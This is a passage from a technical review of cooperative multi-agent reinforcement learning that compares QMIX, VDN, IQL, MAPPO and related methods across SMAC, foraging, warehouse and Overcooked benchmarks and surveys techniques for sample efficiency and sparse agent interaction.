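Most claims about QMIX are based on results from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues introduced. Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI and sees only what is near that unit. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX learned faster and reached higher final performance than IQL, VDN and COMA, with the largest gains on the harder maps and on maps with several types of unit.

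*Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) lists published QMIX win rates of 99% on the map 2s3z, 97% on both 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m, 69% on MMM2 and 58% on 2c_vs_64zg. It gives no step counts, so these figures don't show how quickly QMIX reached those win rates.

The benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues is broader. It covers nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five seeds each, and comes with a code library called EPyMARL. Besides SMAC and small matrix games, it includes three other environments:

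- The particle tasks involve navigation and simple communication, usually with frequent rewards.
- In level-based foraging (LBF), agents collect food on a grid. Some items need several agents to pick them up at the same moment.
- In the multi-robot warehouse (RWARE), robots bring requested shelves to a workstation. Each robot sees a three-by-three block of cells, and the team earns a reward only for a completed delivery.

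The table shows some of the results, scored by the highest average return at any evaluation during training (higher is better). IPPO is independent PPO, in which each agent's critic uses only that agent's information. IQL, VDN and QMIX are off-policy and trained for a tenth as many environment steps as the two on-policy methods.

| Task | Agents | Steps, off-policy / on-policy | IQL | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
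|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle, Speaker-Listener | 2 | 2M / 20M | −18.36 | −15.95 | −11.56 | −13.10 | −10.68 |
| Particle, Tag | 3 | 2M / 20M | 22.18 | 24.50 | 31.18 | 19.44 | 18.52 |
| SMAC, 3s5z | 8 | 4M / 40M | 16.44 | 19.57 | 19.66 | 13.36 | 20.39 |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 10 | 4M / 40M | 13.69 | 18.49 | 18.40 | 11.37 | 17.78 |
| SMAC, 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 4M / 40M | 21.15 | 19.03 | 16.04 | 19.36 | 18.17 |
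| LBF, 10×10 grid | 3 | 2M / 20M | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LBF, 15×15 grid, 3 items | 4 | 2M / 20M | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| RWARE, tiny | 2 | 4M / 40M | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 20.22 | 21.16 |
| RWARE, tiny | 4 | 4M / 40M | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 31.82 | 49.42 |
| RWARE, small | 4 | 4M / 40M | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 19.78 | 27.00 |

Because the sample budgets were unequal, QMIX's wins are stronger evidence than its losses. On MMM2, VDN and QMIX scored higher than MAPPO with a tenth of the samples, and on Tag QMIX led by a wide margin. These are clear wins in sample efficiency. MAPPO's lead on the larger foraging grids is harder to interpret, since QMIX might have caught up if it had been trained for ten times as many steps.

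QMIX and IQL can be compared more fairly because both had the same budget. QMIX scored higher on eight of the nine particle and SMAC tasks, but IQL scored higher on four of the seven foraging tasks and tied on another. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that a foraging agent can do fairly well by walking to the nearest food and trying to pick it up, whatever its teammates do. In a task that simple, QMIX's mixing network may be an unnecessary complication. QMIX also scored well below VDN on the 15×15 grid in the table.

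Sharing network weights between agents improved average returns in every environment except the matrix games, and the benefit seemed to grow as rewards became sparser. A network shared by four agents gets four agents' experience from each environment step, so part of the sample efficiency that researchers attribute to joint training may come from sharing weights. The independent learners in the table also shared weights.

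### The warehouse tasks on which QMIX learned nothing

VDN and QMIX always averaged less than one point per episode on RWARE, while MAPPO scored between 21 and 49. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs sufficiently dense rewards.

Their own results suggest that the problem is not limited to value decomposition. IQL, which does not decompose anything, also failed, as did COMA, an actor-critic method that had the full 40 million steps. IQL, VDN and QMIX may also have failed because their smaller budget gave agents fewer chances to make deliveries and learn from them.

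Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, trained 11 algorithms on equal budgets of 40 million steps each, with five seeds, on harder versions of the same warehouses. CDS, in the table below, extends QPLEX by encouraging agents to behave differently from one another while sharing useful experience.

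| Warehouse | QMIX | QPLEX | CDS | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 0.00 | 0.61 | 4.00 | 2.91 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 0.00 | 11.73 | 27.37 | 17.10 |
| Small, 4 robots | 0.01 | 0.94 | 4.11 | 4.14 |

QMIX therefore still failed with ten times as many steps, though on harder tasks. But QPLEX and CDS, which are also value decomposition methods, both learned something. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite such cases against the claim that decomposition requires dense rewards. QPLEX was unreliable, though. It scored 11.73 ± 10.81, so some runs probably learned very little.

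The same study used 10 million steps on foraging tasks, where a score of 1 means that the team collected all the food. MAA2C, another on-policy method with a centralized critic, did best overall:

| Grid | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 9×9 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 12×12 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 20×20 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
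| 25×25 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 30×30 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Here, unlike in EPyMARL, the on-policy methods' advantage on large grids cannot come from extra samples. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the collapse of QMIX and QPLEX to the number of agents. But the larger teams were also tested on larger grids, where rewards are harder to find by chance, so the results do not separate the two causes.

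The order reversed on Cooperative Pong, in which two agents control paddles to try to keep a ball in play. After 5 million steps, QMIX scored 199.6 and QPLEX 197.8, while MAPPO scored 13.2 and MAA2C −0.3. So on-policy methods do not always learn more from the same number of steps. On a third task, Pistonball, all four methods scored about 991.

QMIX was slower to run, at least on RWARE. The 40 million steps took 46 hours on average, compared with 12 hours for MAPPO.

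### Does a central critic help?

MAPPO and IPPO provide another comparison between CTDE and independent learning, since they differ mainly in the critic's input. When both were trained for the same number of steps in EPyMARL, MAPPO scored higher on 12 of the 19 tasks outside the matrix games, IPPO scored higher on five, and they tied on two, though many of the differences were tiny.

The larger gaps between MAPPO and IPPO fit the idea that central information helps when agents must coordinate but can't see enough of their surroundings. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, MAPPO scored 49.42 and IPPO 31.82. With two robots, the methods scored almost the same. Papoudakis and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar pair of methods. They explained that four robots can block one another in the narrow aisles, while two seldom do.

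Cardei and colleagues got the opposite result on the small warehouse with four robots, also after 40 million steps. IPPO's robots made 2.71 deliveries per episode and MAPPO's made 0.12. MAPPO's robots rarely got in each other's way, but mainly because they did so little. In EPyMARL, MAPPO had scored 27.00 on a task with the same name. The two studies used different software versions and settings, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. A ranking that can reverse like this is weak evidence about central critics in general.

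On small foraging tasks, central information made little difference. Cardei and colleagues found that with two agents and partial observability, MAPPO, IPPO and IQL all had returns between 0.981 and 0.990. IQL collected food about 20% faster and had roughly half the rate of failed pickup attempts.

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) compared all five methods after 2 million steps, with five runs each. In the Reference and Speaker-Listener tasks, one agent knows something that another needs. In Crypto, two agents must communicate without an opponent understanding them. In Adversary, the agents must hide their target from an opponent, and in Disperse, they must spread out over identical zones.

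| Task | IQL | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −36.12 | −38.44 | −28.81 | −34.69 | −34.57 |
| Crypto | 42.38 | 47.70 | −14.34 | 7.99 | 7.31 |
| Speaker-Listener | −27.70 | −25.68 | −18.45 | −20.38 | −19.44 |
| Adversary | 33.46 | 18.69 | 10.45 | 23.54 | 31.83 |
| Disperse | −2.36 | −2.59 | −2.57 | −2.78 | −2.54 |

QMIX was the best of the five methods on the two tasks where an agent needs its partner's information, and the worst on Crypto and Adversary. IQL beat it on three of the five tasks. MAPPO also beat it on three, once by only 0.03. Because MAPPO is on-policy, its results cast doubt on the common belief that on-policy methods always need far more samples. Yu and colleagues also compared MAPPO with off-policy methods at equal numbers of steps, and had already found that it was often competitive in sample efficiency.

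### How much depends on the settings

QMIX's score can depend heavily on training settings such as the exploration schedule. In the Weighted QMIX experiments, plain QMIX won battles on the SMAC map corridor only with the longer exploration schedule. Tests with only the shorter one would have suggested that QMIX could not learn this map.

Scores for the same method also differ between studies. On Speaker-Listener, QMIX scored −11.56 in EPyMARL and −18.45 in the SACHI comparison, both after 2 million steps. The difference is about 7 points, while QMIX and MAPPO were within 1 point of each other in each study. Part of the difference comes from scoring rather than tuning, since EPyMARL reports the best evaluation during training and the SACHI study averages over the end of training.

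Studies also differ in how much they tune the algorithms. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm on only one task per environment, then used the same settings for that environment's other tasks. For RWARE, they tuned on the tiny warehouse with four robots. QMIX scored only 0.30 there, so its failure was not simply due to settings chosen for another task. Papadopoulos and colleagues used EPyMARL's default settings for QMIX and MAPPO, and the original papers' recommended settings for newer methods. They say that preliminary tests showed no significant differences, but the newer methods may still have had an advantage.

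A larger mixing network does not seem to help QMIX much. When Baisero and colleagues made it about four times as large for StarCraft, QMIX performed about the same.

### SMACv2 and Overcooked

A weakness of SMAC as a benchmark is that each map always has the same units in the same starting positions, so agents can specialize in a single battle. SMACv2 varies both. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy specialized for one situation will not work there, so agents must learn one that generalizes.

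QMIX's win rates are much lower on these tasks, at least early in training. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports them for three seeds:

| Scenario | Agents | Steps | QMIX win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 5 | 2.9 million | 26.0% |
| terran_10_vs_11 | 10 | 1.55 million | 5.2% |

These results were measured before training finished, so they do not show how well QMIX could eventually do. Baisero and colleagues trained for more than 9 million steps on nine scenarios, with teams of 5, 10 and 20 agents and five runs per scenario. QMIX sometimes learned quickly at first, but in six of the scenarios it levelled off below the best methods. Q+FIX often started as quickly as QMIX and ended higher.

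The ranking also depends on the measure. By average return, QPLEX finished above QMIX, and QMIX above VDN. By win rate, QPLEX finished last and the other two were about equal. The agents train to maximize return, and SMACv2's rewards do not perfectly match the goal of winning. Q+FIX outperformed all three by both measures.

Other recent results differ on how much room there is for improvement. Tao and colleagues found that MRVF, their method of fitting values in several rounds, had slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 but similar win rates. They attribute this to SMACv2's rewards, which are inherited from SMAC and nearly monotonic. Jo and colleagues report that S2Q learned faster than the other methods and finished higher in all their SMACv2 scenarios, with the largest gains in two of the five-agent scenarios. These results are compatible if QMIX's main weakness on SMACv2 is how it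 explores, as it is on SMAC, because S2Q changes which joint actions the team tries, while MRVF mainly changes what the value function can represent.

Baisero and colleagues tested methods on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver meals. They trained with 20 seeds for 5 million steps on each of five kitchen layouts. QMIX struggled even compared with VDN, which uses a less flexible decomposition. The researchers suggest that the agents can complete meals without much coordination, which may favor simpler methods. A version of Q+FIX still did best on every layout, with a statistically significant lead on four.

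Papadopoulos and colleagues got much worse results on Overcooked. On the Cramped Room layout, QMIX scored 0 after 40 million steps, while MAPPO scored 280. On Coordination Ring, all the algorithms scored almost nothing after 100 million steps, whereas Baisero and colleagues report that every method they tested, including IQL, handled that layout adequately within 5 million. The two studies used different implementations of the game, and one may give more intermediate rewards than the other. Step counts for Overcooked are therefore comparable only within one implementation.

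*VolleyBots* (2025) tests five algorithms on three cooperative volleyball tasks for drones, with five seeds. MAPPO completed all three tasks, while QMIX failed. Intermediate rewards improved performance, especially on the harder tasks.

### What the measurements support

Value decomposition probably needs fewer samples than a fully centralized learner. The direct evidence is limited, since the clearest comparison has only two agents, but the gap should widen with more agents because the number of joint actions grows quickly with team size. None of these studies reports how many steps a fully centralized learner would need to match QMIX on SMAC or RWARE.

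The case for CTDE over independent learning is weaker. QMIX usually beats IQL on SMAC and on tasks where agents hold information their teammates need. But IQL does as well as QMIX or better, with the same number of steps, on most of the foraging tasks and on Crypto, Adversary and Disperse. The broadest comparison with equal budgets, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, includes no independent learners, so it can't show whether CTDE does better than independent learning.

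Reward density matters more when choosing between value decomposition and PPO. With frequent rewards, QMIX sometimes matches or beats MAPPO using a tenth of the samples. With sparse rewards, QMIX may learn nothing in 40 million steps, while MAPPO makes at least some progress.

All the independent learners in these benchmarks trained alongside their teammates, so their results don't show how well separate training works. A study of that would need to give QMIX and separately trained agents the same total number of environment steps, the same rewards and equal tuning, then measure how the separately trained agents perform as a team.

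## Can samples be saved while all agents still train together?

Separate training has to beat the best available joint training, not just the original QMIX. Several techniques let agents that train together learn from fewer samples, or learn more from the same number. Most would also help an agent that trains alone, so a fair comparison would apply them to both joint and separate training.

### More updates per episode

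VDN and QMIX normally make one gradient update after each episode, which on SMAC lasts tens of steps. *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of updates per episode, called the replay ratio, to two or four. Each update uses a batch of 32 stored episodes, so even with one update per episode, QMIX replays each episode about 32 times on average before it leaves the buffer. A ratio of four raises this to about 128.

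Xu and colleagues tested VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on six SMAC maps with five seeds. QMIX learned faster than at the standard ratio on all six maps with four updates per episode, and on five maps with two. On 3s_vs_5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, QMIX won almost no battles within 2 million steps at the standard ratio, but it reached competitive win rates at a higher ratio. Four updates per episode helped QPLEX on only two of the six maps.

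Replaying more data does not produce this gain by itself. VDN's performance collapsed when it made one update with a batch of 128 episodes, which uses as much data as four updates with batches of 32. Doubling the learning rate worked as well as making two updates, but not as well as making four. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting a default setting that changes the weights too slowly.

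Extra updates help only up to a point. With ratios above four, VDN did poorly on the map MMM2, possibly because it overfitted to its current data and then explored badly. At a ratio of four, QMIX learned quickly on MMM2 and 3s5z but seemed to settle on a worse policy. Xu and colleagues also chose the better of the two higher ratios for each map before averaging, which makes the result look better than it is. The method helped least when samples were scarcest, raising QMIX's average win rate only slightly when it had just 500,000 environment steps.

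### Practicing in a learned model

Agents can also save real steps by practicing inside a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the environment will do next. In a team, the model's inputs matter. If a robot's model receives only that robot's observation and action, its predictions become wrong whenever a teammate changes its behavior. A model that receives the true state and the joint action stays valid, because the rules of the environment do not change as the agents learn. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL*, built their method MARCO on this idea. It repeats four steps:

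1. Several copies of the model learn from stored real steps to predict the next state, the reward, the agents' observations and whether the episode ends.
2. The agents train inside a randomly chosen copy, using an ordinary method such as QMIX.
3. A separate exploration policy also trains inside the model. It earns the predicted reward plus a bonus for situations in which the copies' predictions disagree.
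4. The exploration policy collects new real steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested MARCO on three communication tasks. In the switch riddle, one of three agents at a time enters a room with a light switch, and the team wins if an agent correctly announces that everyone has been there. In a harder version, all three must first cross a bridge. For each task, they compared MARCO with the most sample-efficient of IQL, VDN and QMIX, and MARCO used that same method inside its model.

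| Task | Comparison method | Its samples | MARCO's samples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch riddle | IQL | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20 times |
| Reference | QMIX | 1 million | 50,000 | 20 times |
| Switch riddle with bridge | VDN | 600,000 | 50,000 | 12 times |

The policies themselves did not learn in fewer training steps. MARCO moved most of those steps from the real environment into the model.

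Without the exploration policy, MARCO failed on the bridge task. Each agent can end the episode at any step by choosing one of its three actions. If all three agents act at random, the episode ends with probability 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70 at each step. Only one episode in 38 would last beyond three steps, the minimum for the crossing, so the model would be trained on almost no data from the riddle itself.

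Zhang and colleagues also prove that an idealized version of the method needs a number of episodes polynomial in the number of states and joint actions. The method needs samples only to learn the rules of the environment, and searching for a good joint policy inside the learned model then takes only computation. But the bound is still subject to the curse of multiagents because it depends on the number of joint actions. The exploration policy also uses the true state, so it may collect data in situations that the agents could never reach using their own observations.

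### World models on StarCraft

A policy that trains inside a model of the whole team may come to depend on information it won't have during execution. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) addresses this by giving each agent its own small model, which summarizes that agent's history. During training, a joint predictor uses all agents' summaries and actions to predict an embedding, or compact numerical description, of each agent's next observation. The agent's own model then processes this embedding exactly as it would a real observation. The joint predictor isn't needed during execution.

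Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA and DMAWM, another 2026 world model, with QMIX and MAPPO. The table shows win rates averaged over up to three seeds.

| SMAC map | Steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97.3% | 95.7% | 13.7% | 100.0% |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 31.3% | 8.0% |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 83.0% | 65.7% |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0% | 90.0% | 3.0% | 20.7% |
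| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 21.7% | 77.0% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74.0% | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78.3% | 75.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These differences are large, but the budgets are only a fortieth to a tenth of the 4 million steps QMIX had on SMAC in EPyMARL. The common schedule that reduces ε over 50,000 steps would use half of a 100,000-step budget for exploration. On 2s3z, QMIX reached 97.9% after 1.5 million steps in the QSIM experiments. The world models are clearly ahead early on, but the table doesn't show how many steps QMIX would need to catch up. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar early lead over model-free methods on 12 SMAC maps, with a budget of 50,000 samples on the easier ones.

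World models are also unreliable on some tasks. DMAWM's 50.0% on corridor has a standard deviation of 44.9 points, so it must have done very well in some runs and very badly in others. Relative to DMAWM, MA-JEPA did worst on 3s_vs_4z, where units have to approach, hit and retreat repeatedly. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect this pattern lasts longer than the sequences the agents practice on inside the model. Ye and colleagues found that MAZero and MAMBA performed poorly on Overcooked, where rewards are sparse and plans are long. Their own method, MATCHA, did much better, which they attribute partly to better exploration.

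### Advice during training only

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CADP*, argue that CTDE training is less centralized than it could be, because each agent's network still receives only local observations. In their method, agents first learn while exchanging messages, and each agent takes a weighted average of all messages, including its own.

Later in training, an added loss gradually removes teammates' messages. For each agent, this loss is −ln(c), where c is the weight on the agent's own message. In a team of four with equal weights, c is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. When c reaches 1, the loss is zero and the agent no longer uses its teammates' messages, so it can act alone.

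Zhou and colleagues applied this to four existing methods. Each cell shows the win rate without and with CADP:

| Method | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 54% → 66% | 65% → 72% | 25% → 85% |
| QMIX | 43% → 68% | 70% → 84% | 24% → 93% |
| QPLEX | 57% → 73% | 20% → 37% | 8% → 96% |
| MAPPO | 85% → 97% | 96% → 98% | 35% → 90% |

The gradual removal appears to matter. When Zhou and colleagues trained four other communication methods and cut off all messages during execution, these mostly did no better than plain QMIX.

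CADP improves final performance, but the gains come late in training. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the recommended setting starts to remove the messages after 3 million of 4 million steps. Until then, agents that act without messages win almost no games, so stopping training after 2 million steps would leave no usable policy. Starting the removal earlier made little difference to the final result, but the agents then took longer to learn to act alone. CADP also cannot supply information that an agent needs but cannot observe, such as whether a corridor out of its sight is blocked.

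### Pretraining

A team can also start with policies that are already useful. *MA-FPPO* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first trains policies on a fixed dataset of recorded behavior. A generative model learns which actions appear in the data, and a faster network learns to imitate it while favoring actions with higher estimated value. The agents then continue training together in the environment with a form of MAPPO.

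Across 38 comparisons with equal numbers of online steps, this approach scored 29.8% higher on average than MAPPO trained from scratch. That doesn't mean the team needed 29.8% fewer samples. The comparison also leaves out the work of collecting the dataset and the computation for the million offline updates. If a warehouse already has logs of its robots' behavior, using them requires almost no extra data collection, but any data collected specifically for training should be included in the sample count.

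Simpler pretraining does almost as well in some cases. In four tests with 50 million online steps each, Zou and colleagues replaced their pretraining with plain imitation of the recorded actions. Their original method finished between 1.6% and 13% higher. Joint information also helped during fine-tuning, but by varying amounts. When the critic received only local information, the final return fell by a third in one test, a simulated running robot controlled by two agents, and by less than 1% in another.

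When no dataset exists, agents can first explore without any reward. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, compare three goals for this phase:

- The joint goal rewards the team for visiting many different combinations of positions.
- The per-agent goal rewards each agent for covering as many positions as it can by itself.
- The mixture goal pools all the agents' visits and rewards the team for spreading them evenly, so different agents can cover different areas.

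The joint goal scales poorly. Two robots on a 25-cell grid have 625 combinations of positions, and an episode of 50 steps can cover at most 8% of them. The robots can therefore keep producing new combinations without exploring the far side of the grid. With the mixture goal, the same episode provides 100 visits to cover only 25 cells.

Zamboni and colleagues tested this in a two-room task where one agent must stand on a switch to hold the door open for the other. After pretraining with the mixture goal, agents learned a sparse-reward version of the task faster than agents without pretraining. The joint goal made little difference. The per-agent goal was harmful in short episodes because each agent learned to cover what it could reach without help. The tests used only two agents and four runs per method. Reward-free exploration also uses real steps, so it saves samples overall only if it later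 saves more steps than it used, for example because the team will learn several tasks in the same environment.

### Taking turns

In the remedies so far, all agents learn at once, so each still has to adapt to teammates whose behavior keeps changing. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning*, instead let one independent Q-learner update at a time while its teammates' policies stay fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If each agent learns accurately enough during its turn, the joint policy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

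Turn-taking also makes stored data less misleading. Su and colleagues show that teammates' older policies in the replay buffer can distort an agent's targets by at most

(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) · r_max · D

where r_max is the largest reward and D measures how far the teammates' current behavior differs from their average behavior in the buffer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 101, so even a difference of 0.01 allows an error slightly larger than the largest reward. D is usually smaller if only one agent changes at a time.

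The method, MA2QL, used the same number of environment steps as IQL and made the same number of updates per agent. In a random game with three agents and 30 states, it converged in fewer than 100 learning steps, while IQL took about 2,000 and reached a lower return. IQL was ahead early in training on two of three particle tasks, but MA2QL later overtook it. MA2QL also did better than IQL on three simulated robots and two of three SMAC maps. On the third map, both won every battle.

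The early delay occurs because agents wait their turns to learn. If each of ten agents needs 20,000 steps for a turn, a full round takes 200,000 steps, and an agent cannot respond to a teammate's change until its own turn. Agents store data while they wait, so those steps are not entirely lost. Shorter turns reduce the delay, but on a simulated hopping robot with three agents, turns of 4,000 updates left the team stuck with a poorer policy than longer turns did.

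Su and colleagues compared MA2QL only with IQL, so the results don't show whether it beats QMIX. They also gave each agent its own network, which gives up the savings from shared weights. Turn-taking also cannot fix the crate game, because leaving the crate on the ground is already a Nash equilibrium.

HAPPO, an actor-critic method that Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes turns without collecting new data for each agent. The team gathers one batch, and the agents then update one after another on that batch. Each agent takes account of the updates before its own by multiplying the estimated advantage A of a sampled joint action by the other agents' probability ratios:

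A · (new probability of agent 1's action / old probability) · (the same ratio for agent 2) · …

For example, if the first agent's update made its sampled action 1.2 times as likely, the second agent gives that sample 1.2 times as much weight. This adds computing time but no environment steps. In large teams, however, the product of these ratios can become extreme. If nine agents each have a ratio of 1.2, the tenth multiplies the advantage by about 5.2, which makes its update noisier.

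A compromise is to let all agents learn at the same time but at different rates, so that some change slowly while others adapt to them. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, 2023) reports that this approach outperformed other decentralized methods on a set of EPyMARL tasks.

### When samples are cheap

Fast simulators such as JaxMARL run many copies of an environment in parallel, which produces samples quickly but doesn't reduce the number a method needs. Running in parallel can even increase that number. If eight chips each collect a batch and the system merges the batches into a single update, it makes only an eighth as many updates per sample. Ye and colleagues avoid this in MATCHA by using the batches one after another for separate updates.

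Whether saving samples through extra computation is worthwhile depends on how long an environment step takes. On a set of StarCraft-like tasks, MAZero processed 3.5 steps per second and MATCHA 64. Suppose a model-free method needs 20 times as many samples as either of them, but only a tenth of a millisecond of computation per sample. MAZero would then finish sooner than the model-free method only if an environment step took more than about 15 milliseconds, and MATCHA only if it took more than about 0.7 milliseconds.

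Physical robots are well above both thresholds. At one action per second, a million steps take 11.6 days and 50,000 steps take 14 hours. The 40 million steps in the warehouse benchmarks would take more than 15 months, during which the robots would wear out parts and collide with one another. Nor can anyone run a thousand copies of a live system, such as a city's traffic lights. If an accurate simulator exists, the team can do most of its training there and use few real steps. If not, a world model can serve as a substitute, but the data to train it has to come from real steps.

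## What can be gained when agents seldom affect one another?

In many tasks, agents seldom affect one another. Two warehouse robots, for example, may affect each other at a crossing but hardly anywhere else. Researchers call this sparse interaction, and several methods exploit it by learning joint behavior only where agents need it.

### Two robots and a doorway

Suppose two robots carry parcels between two rooms, and the only way through is a doorway one cell wide. The robots can affect each other in two ways. If one stands in the doorway, the other cannot enter, so its next position depends on its teammate. This is an interaction through transitions. If the team also loses a point whenever both robots crowd around the doorway, they interact through rewards. Everywhere else, with s_i and a_i as robot i's position and action, both the transition probabilities and the reward split:

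P(s′ | s, a) = P_1(s_1′ | s_1, a_1) · P_2(s_2′ | s_2, a_2)

R(s, a) = R_1(s_1, a_1) + R_2(s_2, a_2)

Interaction is sparse if these equations fail for only a few combinations of states and actions. *sIPOMDPLite-Net* (Zhang and Doshi, 2022) marks the exceptions with two indicators, one for transitions and one for rewards. Agents need not be close together to interact. In the paper's test task, two robots search a grid for gold, and when either opens the right door, both land in a random neighboring cell, however far apart they are.

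In some tasks, agents affect one another only through the shared reward. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) studies road maintenance, where each agent's work changes only its own schedule, but simultaneous work on nearby roads causes extra traffic delays that lower the whole team's reward. The paper treats sparsity as a matter of degree, which depends on how many combinations of actions interact and how many agents each combination involves.

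If two robots share a building with 100 cells and each has five actions, a fully centralized learner needs a table with 100 × 100 × 25 = 250,000 entries. A robot that considers only its own position needs 100 × 5 = 500, so two robots need 1,000. If the robots interact only when both are in the doorway or the cell on either side of it, a joint table for those cells adds 3 × 3 × 25 = 225 entries. The total is 1,225, or about 0.5% of the full table.

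This saving is relative to a fully centralized learner. If each robot sees only its own position, VDN also has only 1,000 entries, but it cannot make a robot wait when its teammate is in the doorway.

A smaller table also does not necessarily reduce the number of samples needed in proportion to its size. If the robots wander at random and every combination of positions and actions is equally likely, each entry in a robot's own table comes up once in 500 steps, but each joint entry for the doorway comes up only once in 250,000 steps, as often as it would in the full table. The robots can still learn most of the job quickly, and once they know where to take their parcels, they will probably meet at the doorway much more often than they would by chance.

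The joint entries may also leave out states where coordination matters. Scharpff and colleagues note that even when agents interact only through rewards, the optimal value is generally not a sum of local values. For example, a robot ten steps from the doorway might do better to fetch a different parcel first if its teammate is about to come through. Its best action then depends on both positions, although nothing it does at that step affects its teammate. Robots that learn joint values only around the doorway would miss this choice and probably spend a few extra steps waiting.

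### Learning where to coordinate

An early way to represent limited interaction was the coordination graph, which links pairs of agents that must coordinate. Each agent has a utility, and each link has a value that depends on two agents' actions:

Q(a) = Σ Q_i(a_i) + Σ Q_ij(a_i, a_j)

Suppose ten agents with five actions each stand in a line, and each must coordinate only with its neighbors. A value table for each of the nine links has 25 entries, or 225 in total, compared with 9,765,625 for a single table of all joint actions. To find the best joint action, the first agent computes its best reply to each of the second agent's five actions and passes on the resulting values. The second agent adds these to its own values and does the same for the third, and so on down the line. The last agent picks its best action, and then each agent before it, in reverse order, picks its best reply. The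 agents must therefore communicate during execution, and the computation grows quickly if the graph of links has many loops.

Sparse cooperative Q-learning (Kok and Vlassis, 2004) lets the links between agents depend on the state, so two robots can share values at a doorway and act separately elsewhere. But *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2015) points out that these methods cannot learn the graph during training.

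*Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions* (Melo and Veloso, 2011) presents the decentralized sparse-interaction Markov decision process (Dec-SIMDP), which separates the situations in which agents must coordinate, called interaction areas, from the rest. A joint model covers the agents involved in each interaction area, and each agent has an ordinary single-agent model elsewhere. Melo and Veloso also developed a learning algorithm for agents that do not know these areas in advance. Each agent has an extra action, COORDINATE, and learns in which states to use it.

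CQ-learning, from De Hauwere and Vrancx, looks for the interaction states by comparing rewards. For the two robots, it works roughly like this:

1. Each robot learns a policy alone in the building and records the rewards it receives for each action in each cell.
2. The robots then work together, and each compares its new rewards with its records.
3. If the rewards for some move differ significantly from the records, the robot finds out where its teammate was and adds that position to its own state. For example, "west of the doorway" becomes "west of the doorway, with the teammate to the east".
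4. The robot learns new values for the expanded state and keeps its old values for all others.

The method first trains the two robots separately, then adds joint training. But each robot still chooses what looks best for itself, so both may try to go first.

Zhou and colleagues' method, NegoSI, makes the robots negotiate in such states. When a robot's reward differs from what it learned alone, it broadcasts its state and action, and the robots involved create a joint table for that situation. They look for joint actions that satisfy an equilibrium condition. Among those with at least average total value, they choose the one that divides the value most evenly. The update for robot i's joint value is

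Q_i(joint state, joint action) ← (1 − α) Q_i(joint state, joint action) + α [ r_i + γ max Q_i(s_i′, a_i′) ]

The last term comes from the robot's own table, so the update treats the robot as if it continued alone after the encounter. This keeps the joint tables few and small, but a robot may undervalue a move that prevents trouble later.

NegoSI also reduces the number of samples needed through knowledge transfer. The robots first train on an empty grid, where they learn which pairs of moves collide at each relative position. In a new joint state, each pair of moves starts at the robot's own value for its move plus the collision value learned on the empty grid. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the first robot values going up and going right equally, at −1, and the second does the same for down and left. Two of the four combinations lead to a collision, which carries a penalty of 10,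 so they start at −11 while the other two start at −1. The robots can then avoid the collision the first time they meet there.

### Results on grids and in a warehouse

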